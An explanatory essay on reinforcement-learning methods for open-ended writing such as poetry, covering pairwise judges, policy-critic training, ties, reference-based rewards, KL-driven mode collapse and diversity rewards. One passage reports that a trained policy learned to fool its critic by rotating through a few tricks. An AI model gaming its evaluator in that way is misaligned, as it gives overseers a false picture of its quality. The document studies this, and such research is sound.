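Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which was which. They tested it on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring by the low end of the range suits safety better than poetry, because it penalises any poem that some readers love and others hate.

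### The best of a bad group

If all eight poems are about a windmill, the best one still gets the full advantage of +1.53 when the judge compares every pair. A multiple-choice question can likewise mark the less bad of two windmill poems as correct.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, set the level by comparing each of the policy's answers with one written by an expert. A single model acts as both policy and critic. The critic earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie.

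For poetry, they used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' poems with the originals on 256 held-out prompts. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Win rate against the expert's poem | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert poems | 5.9% | 65.4 |
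| Three rounds of DPO | 5.1% | 66.5 |
| Policy and critic | 25.0% | 77.3 |

The expert poems, like the fixed anchors described earlier, make progress visible. But these win rates come from a language model's judgments, and no people compared the poems.

The critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's answer rather than the better one, so a well-trained critic would reject a poem that was better than the expert's but obviously written by a model. The policy also learned to fool the critic by rotating through a few tricks, so Cai and colleagues kept training the critic on old answers. Even then, the rewards for poetry rose and fell during training. The researchers suggest that this could be instability or a sign that several styles are equally valid.

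### What a tie can mean

A judge that must pick a winner reports a preference even when it finds neither response better. This matters more as the policy improves, because the judge has to guess once it can no longer tell the policy's poems from an expert's.

The evidence from Cai and colleagues is too weak to support their claim that the option to declare a tie is crucial. Removing it lowered a small model's accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 38.6%, but each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. They report no results for poetry without the tie option.

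In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the judge compare each pair in both orders, with no option to declare a tie. They drop a pair from the update if the verdict changes.

Neither kind of tie shows why the poems came out equal. A hundred readers may see no difference between them, or fifty may love one and fifty the other. In the second case, a good policy should keep writing both.

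### An answer that isn't on the menu

Suppose a user asks how to make up with a sister after a quarrel. Option A is to write her a letter, and option B is to wait for her to call. The user mentioned that their mother's birthday is next week, and the policy's reasoning includes a better idea, which is for the two of them to plan it together. A multiple-choice question gives no credit for this idea, because the program checks only whether the policy chose the keyed option.

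A pairwise judge can reward a new idea, because the policy writes the answers being compared. VMR-RLVR can do so only in its small share of ordinary training, which Zhang and colleagues added to keep answers from getting shorter.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR) lets the policy write freely but still uses a stored answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* describes how it breaks a good reference answer into parts. The content reward checks for key concepts, such as particular words, and the style reward uses a language model to check stylistic properties. On more than ten benchmarks, RLVRR outperformed both supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data and advanced reward models. The researchers also report that it preserved the variety of the outputs.

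RLVRR's use of key words from a reference answer suits advice on taking a medicine, where most good answers share the same facts, better than it suits poems. If the reference poem supplies the words "rust", "lamp" and "keeper", a poem that instead uses an unanswered radio call to show that the lighthouse is abandoned would lose credit for content. Rewarding key words is less restrictive than making the model choose between whole answers, but it still penalises originality.

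### How a 55% preference becomes 99% of the output

Suppose the policy writes rhymed and free-verse poems equally often, and readers prefer the rhymed ones by 55% to 45%. A rhymed poem wins half its comparisons with other rhymed poems and 55% of those with free-verse poems. A free-verse poem wins 45% of its comparisons with rhymed poems and half of those with other free-verse poems. The rhymed poem's expected win rate is therefore 5 percentage points higher than the free-verse poem's, whatever the mix of styles in the group.

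GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain what such a gap does. If training with a KL penalty of weight β succeeds perfectly, the probability of each answer $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model and $R(y)$ is its reward. From an even start, the odds in favour of rhyme are therefore $\exp(0.05/\beta)$:

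| β | Share of rhymed poems |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

β must be about 0.25 to match the readers' own 55–45 split. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used, and Cai and colleagues used it.

A more decisive judge makes this worse. If it always gave the majority's verdict, rhymed poems would win every comparison with free verse, and the gap in win rates would be 0.5. The share of rhymed poems would then reach 99.3% even with β at 0.1. Counting close comparisons as ties would help, because two styles with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model.

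Training moves toward these shares, but a real run may stop well before reaching them. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which usually widens the gap. But under the formula, a policy that writes almost nothing but rhyme is optimal for the training objective, so the loss of variety is not a failure of optimisation.

### Time is a river

Finished models often give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured the similarity of two answers by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

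A high similarity score does not prove that two answers share an idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so they still show some excess similarity.

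Labelling the ideas directly gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models used a river. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might favour that metaphor too. The team tried to collect a human sample, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

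Neither study shows what caused the repetition. Cao and colleagues come closer, because they measured variety before and after reinforcement learning. They trained small models to play characters and counted the clusters of meaning among each model's responses:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO with single scores | Pairs with a diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
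| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

Training reduced variety in every case, but comparisons don't seem to reduce it much more than single scores do. The largest model produced 1.84 clusters when trained on pairs without the diversity reward, close to the 1.98 from single scores.

### Paying for variety

The diversity reward in the last column depends on how far an answer is from the others. The program splits the group into subgroups, finds the average embedding of each, and measures each answer's distance from its subgroup's average. It then rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1. If four poems lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their diversity rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The program multiplies these rewards by a chosen weight and adds them to the rewards from the pairwise judge.

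The method recovered between a fifth and just over a third of the clusters that GRPO had lost. On the largest model, however, the score for basic response quality fell from 3.11 before training to 2.81 after training on pairs alone, and to 2.60 with the diversity reward added. Combining the diversity reward with single scores instead of pairs produced 7.67 clusters, but the model stayed in character much less well. The distance measure also doesn't distinguish answers that are unusual because they are inventive from those that are unusual because they are wrong.

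The reward also switches off when the distances in a subgroup differ too little. This keeps it from magnifying trivial differences, but a policy that has already collapsed gets no help from it.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the main reward instead. Among answers that score above a threshold, they raise the reward of those that the reference model rarely writes, by just enough to make all the good answers equally probable at the end of training. Their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reports gains in both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example above, the probability of rhyme would settle at about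 52.5%. This is harder to do with real poems, because the program would need to know the probability of the whole style, not just of one poem.

Another option is to change the prompt, which requires no retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the responses they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Evidently, the models can still produce some of the missing variety when prompted for it.

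### People compare art too

Defenders of pairwise judging can point out that people also judge by comparing. Editors choose between submissions, and prize juries argue about which of two novels is better. Absolute scores take more preparation. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench needed eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples, to use a four-level scale.

Ratings also have a weakness that votes avoid. Poem B's mean of 6.6 is meaningful only if a 9 from one reader expresses as much pleasure as a 9 from another, and some people give high marks freely. A few readers with extreme opinions can also outweigh a contented majority, whereas a vote counts everyone equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise the loss of preference strength, but they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

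This is a good defence of comparison as a way to collect opinions, but training uses the results differently. A jury compares a novel with everything its members have read, while a judge in training might compare a response only with seven others that the same model wrote for the same prompt. Prize-givers can also decline to choose a winner, as the Pulitzer board did for fiction in 2012. A poet who narrowly loses a prize can go on writing in the same style, while a policy trained with a weak KL penalty may almost stop writing free verse because 55% of readers prefer rhyme.
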